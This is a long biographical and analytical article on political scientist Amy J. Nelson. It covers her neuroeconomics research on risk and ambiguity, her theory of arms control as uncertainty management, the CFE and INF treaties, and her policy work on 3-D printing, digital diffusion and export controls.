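# Amy J. Nelson: career and work on arms control and emerging technology

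## Education and early career, to 2021

Amy J. Nelson is an American political scientist who studies arms control and how new technologies affect it. She directs the Future Security Scenarios Lab at New America, a think tank in Washington, and teaches a course on weapons proliferation at Georgetown University. Many arms control agreements put numerical limits on specific kinds of weapons. These limits work well enough while the weapons stay the same and each side has a fair idea of what the other owns. Nelson studies cases where negotiators lack that information, or where the technology changes after they sign. She came to the subject through philosophy, French intellectual history and a neuroscience laboratory.

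### Basic terms

Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons, intended to make war less likely or less destructive. Unlike disarmament, which aims to get rid of a weapon altogether, it can leave rivals with large arsenals. Because rivals have reason to cheat, most serious agreements include verification, meaning inspections, data exchanges and monitoring to check that each party complies. Satellites can count missile silos, but counting the warheads on a missile usually takes an inspector on the ground.

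Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to more states or groups. Governments try to slow it partly through export controls, which require companies to get a license before sending weapons, certain sensitive goods or the technical data behind them abroad. Emailing a blueprint can count as an export. These rules are hard to set for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts parts for an airliner may also cut parts for a missile, so a strict rule hurts ordinary trade, while a loose one may help arm an adversary.

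### Stanford, Paris and New York

Nelson graduated from Stanford University in 2000 with an honors degree in philosophy. Her CV lists a thesis on what studies of attention reveal about the architecture of the mind. In a career interview for the site Women in Foreign Policy (Bowie, 2017, *Amy J. Nelson*), she said it compared how philosophers speak about the mind with how neuroscientists speak about the brain. She had spent part of 1999 at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems. After graduating, she worked for a year in a Stanford laboratory that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study visual perception and consciousness. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers treat as a sign of neural activity.

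She then earned a master's in French studies from Columbia University, studying at Reid Hall, the university's center in Paris. She concentrated on modern French intellectual history and wrote a thesis on written history as a system of representation. She told Bowie that she had arrived without much French.

From March 2003 to December 2004, Nelson was a research assistant in the Laboratory of Neuroeconomics at New York University. Neuroeconomics combines economists' models of choice with measurements of the brain. By her own account, she led the laboratory's adoption of human fMRI, gathered and analyzed data, and tested the decision-making of 15 people. Her laboratory work is best known for an experiment reported in *Neural Representation of Subjective Value under Risk and Ambiguity* (Levy, Snell, Nelson et al., 2010), whose other co-authors were Aldo Rustichini and Paul Glimcher.

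### Risk, ambiguity and the 2010 study

Decision scientists call a choice risky when its odds are known, as in a bet on a fair coin, and ambiguous when they are unknown, as in a bet on a coin that someone may have bent.

Scholars long disputed whether the distinction matters. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how mid-century theorists nearly eliminated it by arguing that people can always assign their own probabilities to uncertain events, which makes ambiguity one more kind of risk. Daniel Ellsberg, then also an analyst of nuclear strategy, challenged that argument in 1961 with the Ellsberg paradox. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single set of probabilities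 fits both preferences, because anyone who thinks red unlikely in the second urn ought to think black likely there.

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Levy and colleagues wanted to find out whether the brain also uses separate systems to value the two kinds of bet, or one system for both. They scanned people choosing between lotteries that varied in the amount of money on offer and in either the probability of winning or how ambiguous that probability was.

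*Measuring the Subjective Value of Risky and Ambiguous Options using Experimental Economics* (2012), a later methods paper that shares Levy and Glimcher as authors, sets out the procedure step by step. Each lottery corresponds to a real envelope of 100 red and blue poker chips. The screen shows the mixture as a stack, with a dollar amount beside the winning color. The subject sees the whole stack in a risky lottery, but a gray panel covers the middle of it in an ambiguous one. If the panel covers half the stack, the envelope may hold anywhere from 25 to 75 red chips. Red is the winning color in half of the trials and blue in the other half, so the hidden chips cannot favor the bet overall. The alternative on every trial is a 50% chance of $5.

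The experimenters take steps to keep the choices honest. Subjects sign across the seals of the envelopes beforehand, so they can check later that nobody has changed the contents. They don't learn any results while in the scanner, because results would give them information about the hidden chips and reduce the ambiguity. Afterwards, they pick one or a few trials at random and play those for real money.

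The researchers then fit a formula to each person's choices:

SV = (p − β × A/2) × V^α

SV is the subjective value, or what the bet is worth to that person. V is the amount of money and p is the probability of winning, which the formula sets at 0.5 for ambiguous bets. A is the share of the stack behind the panel, which is zero for a risky bet. The other two numbers describe the person. An α below 1 indicates aversion to risk, because each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. A β above zero indicates aversion to ambiguity, because the person acts as though most of the hidden chips were losing ones.

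An invented person has α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 and dislikes both. The arithmetic is short because an exponent of 0.5 is a square root.

| Bet | p | A | Subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, 50 of 100 chips win (the fixed alternative) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12 |
| $9.50, 50 of 100 chips win | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × √9.5 ≈ 1.54 |
| $9.50, half of the chips hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 × √9.5 ≈ 1.08 |
| $18, 25 of 100 chips win | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 × √18 ≈ 1.06 |

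With known odds, this person happily takes the bet on $9.50. With half of the chips hidden, the term in brackets falls from 0.5 to 0.35, as if only 35 chips in the envelope could win. The person now slightly prefers the bet on $5, even though the prize is the same and nothing in the setup makes the hidden chips unfavorable. The last row shows plain risk aversion. This person turns down the bet on $18 with every chip in view, even though it pays more on average than the fixed alternative ($4.50 against $2.50).

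Real choices are noisier than that, so the model uses the gap between two bets' subjective values to calculate the probability of choosing one over the other. Another number sets how sharply the person responds to the gap. If that number is 5, the invented person takes the $9.50 bet about 89% of the time when the odds are known and about 45% of the time when half the chips are hidden.

Using α and β, the researchers calculated what each lottery was worth to each subject, then looked for brain regions whose activity followed that value. Levy and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, followed subjective value under both conditions. They found no region that tracked value under only one. Across people, though, aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity were largely uncorrelated, so someone who is bold about known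 odds may be timid about unknown ones. The two attitudes seem to be separate traits that feed into a common valuation system.

Later experiments leave the neural result less settled. Blankenstein and van Duijvenvoorde (2019), in *Neural tracking of subjective value under risk and ambiguity in adolescence*, scanned 188 people aged 12 to 22 and did not find the same positive value signal under ambiguity. Their ambiguous gambles all had fully hidden odds and prizes between €31 and €34, so the test was not a close repeat of the first one. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (2015), which Levy co-authored, had usable data from 32 adults and also found no such signal under ambiguity in the regions tested. The behavioral formula has held up better, and researchers have since used it to study people with post-traumatic stress, as in *Neural valuation of rewards and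 punishments in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2023).

This research studied individuals in scanners, so it is not evidence about how government delegations bargain. Nelson seems to have been aware of the problem. In 2012 she and Alexander Theodoridis published an article in *Political Psychology* calling for caution and patience about political neuroscience. The framework she took into political science was the habit of asking what people know about the odds when they choose, and how they behave when they don't know them.

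### Berkeley

Nelson earned a master's degree in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 and a doctorate there in December 2013. Her master's essay was on rational theories of international relations. In the summers of 2007 and 2009 she worked in a Berkeley research group on biological weapons, studying why dual-use biological materials tend to escape state ownership.

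Her dissertation was on arms control and uncertainty. Steven Weber chaired the committee, which also included Robert Jervis of Columbia, known for work on misperception between states, and Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on risk and rational choice. The pairing was unusual for a thesis on weapons treaties, but it fit Nelson's background. A fellowship from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) supported the project in 2010 and 2011, according to IGCC's *Amy Nelson*.

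### Vienna and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty

From September to December 2011, Nelson was an intern with the US arms control delegation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Vienna. The OSCE is a security body whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe. She prepared documents for its meetings, attended them, sat in on weekly consultations with NATO allies, dealt with other countries' delegations and drafted cables to Washington. The meetings she covered included those of the body that oversees the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Much of the delegation's business concerned the Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty.

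The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It capped five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, for example. The limits were meant to deprive either side of the means for a surprise offensive. To verify compliance, the parties exchanged detailed data on their forces every year and accepted inspections at short notice.

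By the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, so limits that balanced one bloc against the other made little sense. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version of the treaty with ceilings for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007. During Nelson's internship, diplomats were trying to modernize an agreement that Russia, its largest eastern party, no longer observed. In November 2011, while she was in Vienna, the United States stopped giving Russia the data that the treaty required. Russia formally withdrew in 2023.

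Nelson told Bowie that in Vienna she "realised this uncertainty was everywhere" and wanted to explore it with theory. Her interest predated the internship. In September 2010 she had presented a conference paper on uncertainty in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the US-Soviet nuclear negotiations that ended in 1972. Vienna gave her a current example to add to the historical one, and she used the time for dissertation research, according to the Stimson Center's *Amy Nelson*.

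### Export controls at the State Department

Nelson finished the dissertation in Washington. From September 2012 to October 2013 she was a visiting fellow at the North American office of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and at the Stimson Center, a security think tank, where she built a dataset of arms control negotiations. For most of that time she also had a visiting position at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

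From December 2013 to August 2015 she was a policy analyst, employed as a contractor, at the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The directorate licenses exports of American weapons under the Arms Export Control Act. The detailed rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), list controlled military items and also cover related technical data and services. A company generally needs the directorate's approval to sell a listed item abroad or share its design with a foreign partner.

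The Obama administration was then rewriting these rules. Its Export Control Reform initiative moved many less sensitive items, such as ordinary parts for military vehicles, from the State Department's list to a more flexible one at the Commerce Department. Nelson worked with the team that updated the ITAR. She assessed how emerging technologies affected the existing regulations and whether they were compatible with American obligations to treaty partners and allies. She also spent time in the compliance office, where she helped a deputy assistant secretary report violations of the Act to Congress.

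In this job she saw a different part of the field than she had in Vienna. The CFE Treaty covered tanks and aircraft, which inspectors can count, whereas export officials have to decide which items belong on a control list and revise it as technology changes.

### Fellowships and National Defense University

Nelson was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2015 and 2016. She began a book manuscript there on what she called next-generation arms control and worked on policy questions including nuclear safeguards and the export of sensitive weapons data. She then held a nonresident fellowship in the Stimson Center's conventional defense program until December 2017.

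In November 2016, Nelson began a longer affiliation with the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), part of the University of Maryland. Her projects there included research on how weapons-relevant knowledge spreads in digital form and a comparison, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, of how the United States and Germany develop dual-use technology. From July 2017 to July 2018, she was a Robert Bosch Foundation Fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations in Berlin. She studied Germany's development of new weapons technologies, the prospects for building weapons jointly with the United States, and whether the two countries could lead a new effort to stop such technologies from spreading.

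In August 2018 Nelson became a research fellow at National Defense University in Washington, a Defense Department school for military officers and civilian officials. She worked on the intersection of emerging technology and arms control at its Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. She helped teach a course on deterrence, advised students and served as deputy director of the center's graduate fellows program. She also provided policy support on future treaty verification to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and worked on a forum for people who teach about these weapons, meant to fill gaps in military and civilian courses.

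She also held two outside roles while in this post. From September 2019 she sat on the advisory board of the Missile Dialogue Initiative, an International Institute for Strategic Studies program that brings together specialists to discuss missile technology. In June 2020 she began teaching graduate courses for Missouri State University's defense studies department, one on science, technology and defense policy and one on the theory and practice of arms control. By then she was also publishing regularly on new military technologies. Her fellowship at National Defense University ended in August 2021, a month before she started at the Brookings Institution.

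## Her theory of arms control, from the 2013 dissertation to the 2026 book

For more than a decade, Nelson has argued that arms control negotiators focus too much on dangers they can already name, such as a particular missile. She wants them to write agreements that keep working when something unexpected happens. She first made this argument in her dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), and gave a shorter version in a CISSM working paper, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018). A book followed in September 2026.

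### Odds that nobody knows

The working paper starts from the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and ambiguity, where they are unknown, though Nelson calls the latter "uncertainty." Only a negotiator who knows the odds can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total.

Nelson thinks arms control negotiators usually don't know the odds they face. They don't know exactly which weapons a rival owns or what it plans to do with them. They struggle to compare unlike weapons, and they suspect that the rival's data are false or that it came to the talks to gather intelligence. They can't foresee wars elsewhere, changes of government or new inventions. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), for example, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan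 after the negotiators had finished. Intelligence agencies estimate what rivals have and intend, but Nelson argues that with so much unknown, those estimates rarely deserve much confidence. Governments that treat them as real odds set goals that don't account for the world's complexity.

She looks for mental shortcuts specific to arms control, which she calls "security-specific heuristics," rather than assuming that states think like people. Governments often arrive at a position through compromise among agencies, so a bias that psychologists find in individuals may not appear in a delegation.

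### Three shortcuts

Worst-case thinking means setting goals based on the most terrible outcome, such as a surprise nuclear attack. Nelson's example is President Dwight Eisenhower, who expected nuclear war to destroy civilization and, she writes, came to favor cutting the American arsenal whatever the Soviet Union did. She thinks equal arsenals might have been more stable. Eisenhower is an awkward example because the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000 while he was president. Ronald Reagan is a better one, since Nelson argues in the dissertation that a fear of nuclear holocaust made him willing to abolish whole classes of nuclear weapons at the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev.

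Limited-theater-of-war thinking means planning for a war that stays within one region or one kind of weapon. It leads to separate limits for separate weapons and ignores the chance that a war fought with tanks could escalate to nuclear missiles. At Reykjavik, the two leaders bargained over their own missiles as if no other weapons would be used, and they left British and French missiles out of the count. Nelson allows that the decision to exclude those missiles may have been partly political.

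Low-dimension thinking means replacing a hard question with one that a number can answer. Nobody can say with much confidence what would happen in a war, so negotiators compare how many weapons each side owns. Nelson takes this point from Robert Jervis, who sat on her dissertation committee. This approach went wrong in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but not the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that could carry three, a gain of up to 1,100 warheads with no additional launchers.

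Negotiators may have other reasons for the same choices. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which examines the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defenses, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A government may insist on counting launchers as a shortcut, or because it is ahead in launchers. It is impossible to tell which from the text of a treaty, but transcripts and memoirs, which Nelson uses for Reykjavik, help somewhat.

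### Risk reduction and uncertainty management

Nelson argues that the shortcuts push negotiators toward risk reduction. She recommends uncertainty management instead.

| | Risk reduction | Uncertainty management |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a known loss smaller or less likely | Keep the agreement useful as conditions change |
| Typical terms | Ceilings, freezes, bans on a class of weapon | Inspections, data exchanges, limits across several kinds of weapon |
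| Scope | Narrow | Broad |
| Duration | Often short | Long |
| When conditions change | Let the agreement lapse, or replace it | Amend it, or take the problem to a standing commission |

Nelson argues that risk reduction can make agreement easier, because a ceiling gives negotiators a precise target, but that the resulting agreement tends not to last.

Nelson advises governments to think through events that could later wreck a deal, including ones outside military planning, before talks open. Once talks begin, she says, governments should use them to gather information. She cites Gerald Ford's 1974 meeting with Leonid Brezhnev in Vladivostok, where the American side wanted to find out what the Soviet arsenal contained and the two leaders agreed on a framework for SALT II.

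Nelson argues that an agreement should include what the legal scholar Edwin Smith calls dynamic obligations, duties that the parties can adjust by consent while keeping the treaty's purpose. They can make these adjustments in a standing commission, such as the CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group. She prefers broad, long-lasting agreements but accepts that a short, limited one is sometimes the best available.

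The two strategies overlap more than the table suggests. Inspections reduce risk by discouraging cheating and help manage uncertainty by supplying information. Nelson acknowledges the overlap. The dissertation puts the right to withdraw under risk reduction, while the working paper lists it as a tool of uncertainty management, with a warning that it can weaken trust.

Expiry dates are a bigger problem. Nelson associates short durations with risk reduction, but Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist whose work Nelson builds on, treats a fixed term followed by renegotiation as a form of flexibility, and finds that states choose it more often when uncertainty is high. If Koremenos is right, a treaty that lapses after ten years may be a sensible response to uncertainty, and Nelson should count its short term as flexibility rather than risk reduction.

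### The dataset

To find out which agreements last, Nelson compiled data on 43 negotiations from 1945 to 2010, 21 bilateral and 22 multilateral. The earliest is the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and the latest is New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States took part in all of them. Students at Berkeley and interns at SIPRI researched each case and recorded the course of the talks, each party's goals and concerns, the terms of any agreement, and later violations and withdrawals. They also noted possible sources of uncertainty, such as an approaching election or doubts about a rival's data.

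Thirty-five of the negotiations produced an agreement. Nelson expected talks about weapons limits to succeed more often, but they didn't. Talks that sought limits on nuclear weapons succeeded in 8 of 11 cases, while talks that sought only transparency succeeded in 7 of 8. She concluded that "it would be an overstatement to say the data support that claim." The working paper still keeps a softened version of the claim, so half of the trade-off at the center of her theory rests on case studies.

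Her other claim, that broad agreements last longer, had more support. She scored each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point each for breadth, verification, data exchange, review conferences, warning systems, lines of communication and other confidence-building measures. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more. Violations also seemed rarer when agreements combined weapons limits with transparency measures. They occurred in one of seven such agreements, compared with three of the 11 that dealt only with nuclear weapons.

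These numbers are so small that one more violation in the group of seven would have raised its rate to 29%, above the 27% for the nuclear agreements. Nelson also suspected that her categories were faulty, because they were based on the goals of the talks rather than the terms of the treaty. The CFE Treaty, which she praises for its inspections and data exchanges, counts as a conventional-weapons agreement with no transparency component. She had no second set of coders to check the first. The coding software couldn't handle protocols or renegotiations of existing agreements, so the dataset leaves out much of the adaptation that she wants treaties to allow.

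Even a strong correlation between inspections and how long agreements last would leave the cause in doubt. States that already intend to keep an agreement have less to fear from inspectors, so they may accept more inspections. The agreement would then last because of their intentions.

The same problem affects her advice about deadlines. Most talks ended within four years, whether they succeeded or failed, and only about half of those that ended in the following six years succeeded. Nelson suggests setting a four-year deadline or putting in less effort after four years. But hard disputes probably take longer to settle, and a deadline wouldn't make them easier.

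Events since 2013 have also weakened the claim about durability. In the dissertation, Nelson described the CFE Treaty as arguably the broadest and most durable arms control treaty in history. Russia had already suspended its participation by then, and it has since withdrawn. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, which is almost entirely about transparency, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

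### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a useful test of the theory because it worked for many years and then collapsed. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having nuclear or conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001.

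Some of the shortcuts that Nelson criticizes helped the negotiators reach an agreement. Earlier talks had stalled partly because the two sides could not agree how to count Soviet SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, against American Pershing IIs, which carried one. A total ban made that comparison unnecessary. It also made cheating easier to spot, because any missile is a violation under a ban, while under a ceiling of 100 missiles inspectors have to find the 101st.

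The negotiators also left out British and French missiles, along with weapons launched from ships and aircraft. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had tied intermediate-range missiles to a broad package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. In February 1987 he agreed to deal with the missiles separately, and the two countries had a treaty by December. In Nelson's terms, they succeeded after moving from a broad package toward risk reduction. But they added intrusive inspections and set no expiry date.

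In 2019 Nelson and Justin Anderson published an article on the treaty in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Its title calls the treaty "a spectacular, inflexible, time-bound success." She also wrote about it that year for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The treaty was clearly inflexible. It bound the two superpowers and later the Soviet successor states, but not China, which built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Russia also complained that some American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, a problem the negotiators had little reason to consider in 1987.

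In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. The United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019, citing the Russian missile. American officials had also complained that the treaty barred the United States from building missiles that China was free to build.

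More flexible terms might not have saved the treaty. The parties could already amend it, and they had a standing body for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving this one. In 2007 Washington and Moscow invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. So the parties already had some of the mechanisms that Nelson recommends but couldn't agree on how to use them.

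In *No Losers*, George Perkovich attributes the breakdown of the Cold War arms control system to domestic politics that punish compromise, as well as to new technologies and rivalries among more than two countries. Nelson's theory can accommodate the technologies and the additional rivals, but domestic politics is harder to fit into it because no treaty clause can make a compromise popular at home.

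Nelson sees treaty decay as a cause of bad politics as well as a symptom. Her website's *Publications* page lists a later *Bulletin* article in which she argues that the dismantling of Europe's security order began with the erosion of its arms control treaties. The influence could easily run both ways, because hostile governments neglect treaties and have less reason to trust each other without inspections.

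### The Arms Control Paradox

Stanford University Press published Nelson's *The Arms Control Paradox* on September 15, 2026. According to the publisher, the paradox is that growing uncertainty makes agreements covering many actors and weapons more necessary but also much harder to reach.

In the dissertation, Nelson used the word "paradox" for a different problem, that the methods which make an agreement easy to reach work against long-term peace. Better methods could fix that. The problem in the book comes partly from conditions that even a skilled negotiator can do little about. Major powers are militarizing space, private companies are developing technology quickly, and older assumptions about openness and reciprocity no longer hold.

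Nelson proposes an adaptive approach that manages ambiguity instead of trying to eliminate it. The description of her 2026 book criticizes earlier arms control for "rigid verification and technical controls." This is a change of tone from 2013, when she credited the CFE Treaty's success to its intrusive inspections and data exchanges. The two positions are compatible if she is criticizing inspection rules that can't be updated.

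The paradox still applies to adaptive agreements. A clause that lets the parties revise limits later is one more thing for them to argue about during negotiations. A country that expects to be weaker in ten years may want limits that cannot be revised. One option in the dissertation is to begin with transparency measures that need not be legally binding. Four of the seven transparency-only agreements in her dataset were not legally binding.

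The publisher's page carries three endorsements. Francesca Giovannini of Harvard calls the book a roadmap for a new era of diplomacy, and Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service praises its overview of past efforts. The third is by Anne-Marie Slaughter, the chief executive of New America, where Nelson works. Endorsements are part of a book's marketing, and scholarly journals often take a year or more to review a book.

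### When doubt makes agreement possible

The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, comes close to reversing the paradox. She catalogs about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that some kinds of uncertainty make them more likely. She points mainly to political change inside a country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, which gives rivals a reason to doubt what they used to believe about that country.

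A state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign a treaty. If it becomes less sure, a treaty may be worth trying, as long as inspections limit the damage from a wrong guess. Vaynman calls this "risking." She also describes "hedging," in which states that used to cooperate informally become less confident and write an agreement with light reporting requirements.

In an invented example of how risking works, a treaty is worth 4 to a country if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the country loses 6 without inspections but only 2 with them, because it finds out sooner. Staying out of the treaty is worth 0.

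| Chance that the rival cheats | Treaty without inspections | Treaty with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −5.0 | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2.0 | 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 |

Signing makes sense only in the bottom right-hand case, where the country still thinks its rival will probably cheat but is no longer confident enough to stay out.

Vaynman applies the argument to the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach a deal.

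Vaynman and Nelson mean different things by uncertainty. Vaynman applies the term only to whether a rival has strong incentives to cheat. She expresses this as a probability, with uncertainty greatest at 50%. Decision scientists would call that risk. Nelson means that nobody can supply a reliable probability, and she applies the idea to weapons, technology and world events as well as to a rival's intentions. Doubts about a new leader could well encourage a treaty while ignorance about a new weapon prevents one.

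Nelson and Vaynman disagree about changes of leadership, which Nelson says make talks harder. She quotes Reagan refusing to accept limits on SDI at Reykjavik. "Who knows?" he asked. "Governments change." A year later, in Vaynman's account, similar doubts helped produce the INF Treaty. Inspections may explain the difference. Reagan saw missile defense as insurance against Soviet cheating, and the Reykjavik deal would have restricted it, whereas the INF Treaty provided insurance through inspections. Nelson's dataset might have helped settle the matter, but she left the full analysis of how uncertainty affected the talks for later work.

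They also disagree about the risks of inspections. In the dissertation, Nelson suggested that states have little to lose from long-term transparency. Vaynman points out that inspectors may learn things that would help their country in a war. In 1988, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect on America's own security. If openness is that risky, many governments will turn down the broad, heavily inspected agreements that Nelson recommends, even if those agreements would last longer.

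## Emerging technology, arms control and the Brookings years

Nelson's theory of arms control deals with what negotiators don't know. In 2015 she began writing about technology, and this work addresses the more practical problem that officials can know a technology is dangerous and still have no good way to stop it from spreading.

### 3-D printing

In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that 3-D printing could help countries make parts for nuclear weapons. Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, agreed that the technology mattered but thought guns should be the first concern, since hobbyists were already printing them.

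A 3-D printer builds an object layer by layer from a computer-aided design (CAD) file. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a nonprofit in Texas, posted files for a printable handgun online. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which Nelson joined later that year, told it to take them down while officials decided whether posting them amounted to an unlicensed export of arms. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. Defense Distributed sued, citing its constitutional rights, and officials later concluded that the export rules did cover the files. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the files go online, but a group of states then went to court to block their release. Commerce Department rules now restrict posting gun files that are ready to print.

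Printing a part for a nuclear program is much harder. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, so their rotors need an exceptionally strong material, such as maraging steel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear-related goods to restrict, already covered some of what someone trying to build a bomb would need.

| Needed to print a rotor | The position in 2015, according to Nelson |
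|---|---|
| Design file | Governments can restrict its export, but little stops someone from posting it online |
| Maraging steel powder | The suppliers' controls apply to the powder as well as the solid metal |
| Printer that fuses metal powder | A gap in the controls, and the one to close next |
| Finishing work | Takes expertise, and engineers are still developing the methods |

Even a perfect rotor is only one part of a centrifuge, and a weapons program needs a great many centrifuges. Nelson therefore recommended only controls on particular kinds of printers, based on their technical details, and saw no need for a new international framework. She also worried that treating printing as a nuclear problem would isolate the people working on it from those dealing with guns, missiles and malware, who faced the same difficulty with files.

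Her ranking of the dangers has held up. In *Printers of Mass Destruction*, Siluianov (2024) describes printed guns being used in wars, terrorist attacks and homicides, but still treats printed nuclear components as an open question.

### Files and firms

Nelson went on to study the weak point in the table, the design file, as a general problem. According to her Brookings CV, the Stanley Foundation funded her research on digital diffusion, the spread of weapons-relevant knowledge as data and software, and commissioned a policy brief from her, *Digital Dilemmas*, published in June 2017. She set out the idea in a lecture in Italy in January 2018, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Arms Control Regimes*.

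In the lecture she paired diffusion with latency. A country that obtains a design may lack the skills or machines to use it, but it can acquire those later, and its rivals may notice only when the finished weapon appears. Missile designs are harder for inspectors to track than tanks in a depot because they can be stored on any computer and copied without removing the original. Nelson also complained that in many agreements countries give up weapons that were already going out of date.

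Another difficulty is that much of the new technology comes from private companies. A government that pays for a new missile can usually decide who else gets it. It has less say over a commercial product it buys and adapts, because the maker already has other customers. In CISSM's *Innovation and Its Discontents* (2020), Nelson compared how the United States and Germany develop AI and 3-D printing and argued that the way a military obtains a technology affects how well the state can control it afterward.

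Nelson found that American planners were so anxious about falling behind their rivals that they gave little thought to protecting what they developed. American export policy was still based on the idea that the United States had a monopoly on advanced technology and was doing its allies a favor by selling it to them. Germany focused more on industry than on weapons. She thought the German model was more efficient and profitable than the American one, but Germany's commitment to open markets gave foreign companies fairly easy access.

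She mainly recommended that every requirement for new military technology include money to prevent its diffusion. She also wanted the United States and its European allies to agree on a short list of "crown jewels" that deserve the strictest protection. Such a list would be easier to enforce, but somebody has to guess early which inventions will matter, and even the companies developing a dual-use product may not know.

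### Brookings and the control lists

Nelson joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in September 2021 and was a David M. Rubenstein Fellow until 2023. She was then a fellow in its Foreign Policy program and its Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology. Brookings now lists her as a former expert but does not say when she left. She probably left after May 2023, the date of the latest entry on a Forum on the Arms Trade page that describes her as a Brookings fellow.

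In March 2022 Nelson published an article on digitization and export controls in *The Nonproliferation Review*. The next month she made her case to general readers in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson 2022), arguing that inventions now arrive faster than officials can add them to control lists, and that many are software, which the lists handle badly.

Her main example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added software for breaking into networks, hoping to keep it away from governments that spy on their own citizens. The wording also covered tools that security companies use to find and fix flaws. Companies objected that the rule would make it harder to warn one another about attacks or pay researchers abroad to report bugs. The United States then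 negotiated narrower controls with its partners.

Other technologies fit several lists. In her 2018 lecture, Nelson noted that drones appeared on the Missile Technology Control Regime's control list and both Wassenaar lists, and that diplomats also discussed them at a United Nations forum on inhumane weapons. She wants officials from these bodies to exchange information, which she calls cross-regime harmonization.

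Categories cause the same problem in treaties. New START limited long-range missiles and heavy bombers, so it did not cover Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo. Nelson wrote that Russia's "exotic" new systems seemed to fall under the treaty but had not yet come under control. That claim is too broad, because the Avangard, a maneuvering warhead carrier, rides on a long-range missile that the treaty covered, and Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors in 2019. The treaty could cover some new weapons as long as both sides were willing.

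Governments have usually closed gaps in export controls after a shock. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, and tightened its dual-use list in the early 1990s after discovering how far Iraq had gone with uncontrolled equipment. (The 2022 article names Iran, but Nelson's lecture correctly names Iraq.) Nelson doubts this method can keep up. She called the prognosis "poor" and urged officials to update the lists faster, involve industry throughout and start from threats instead of particular technologies.

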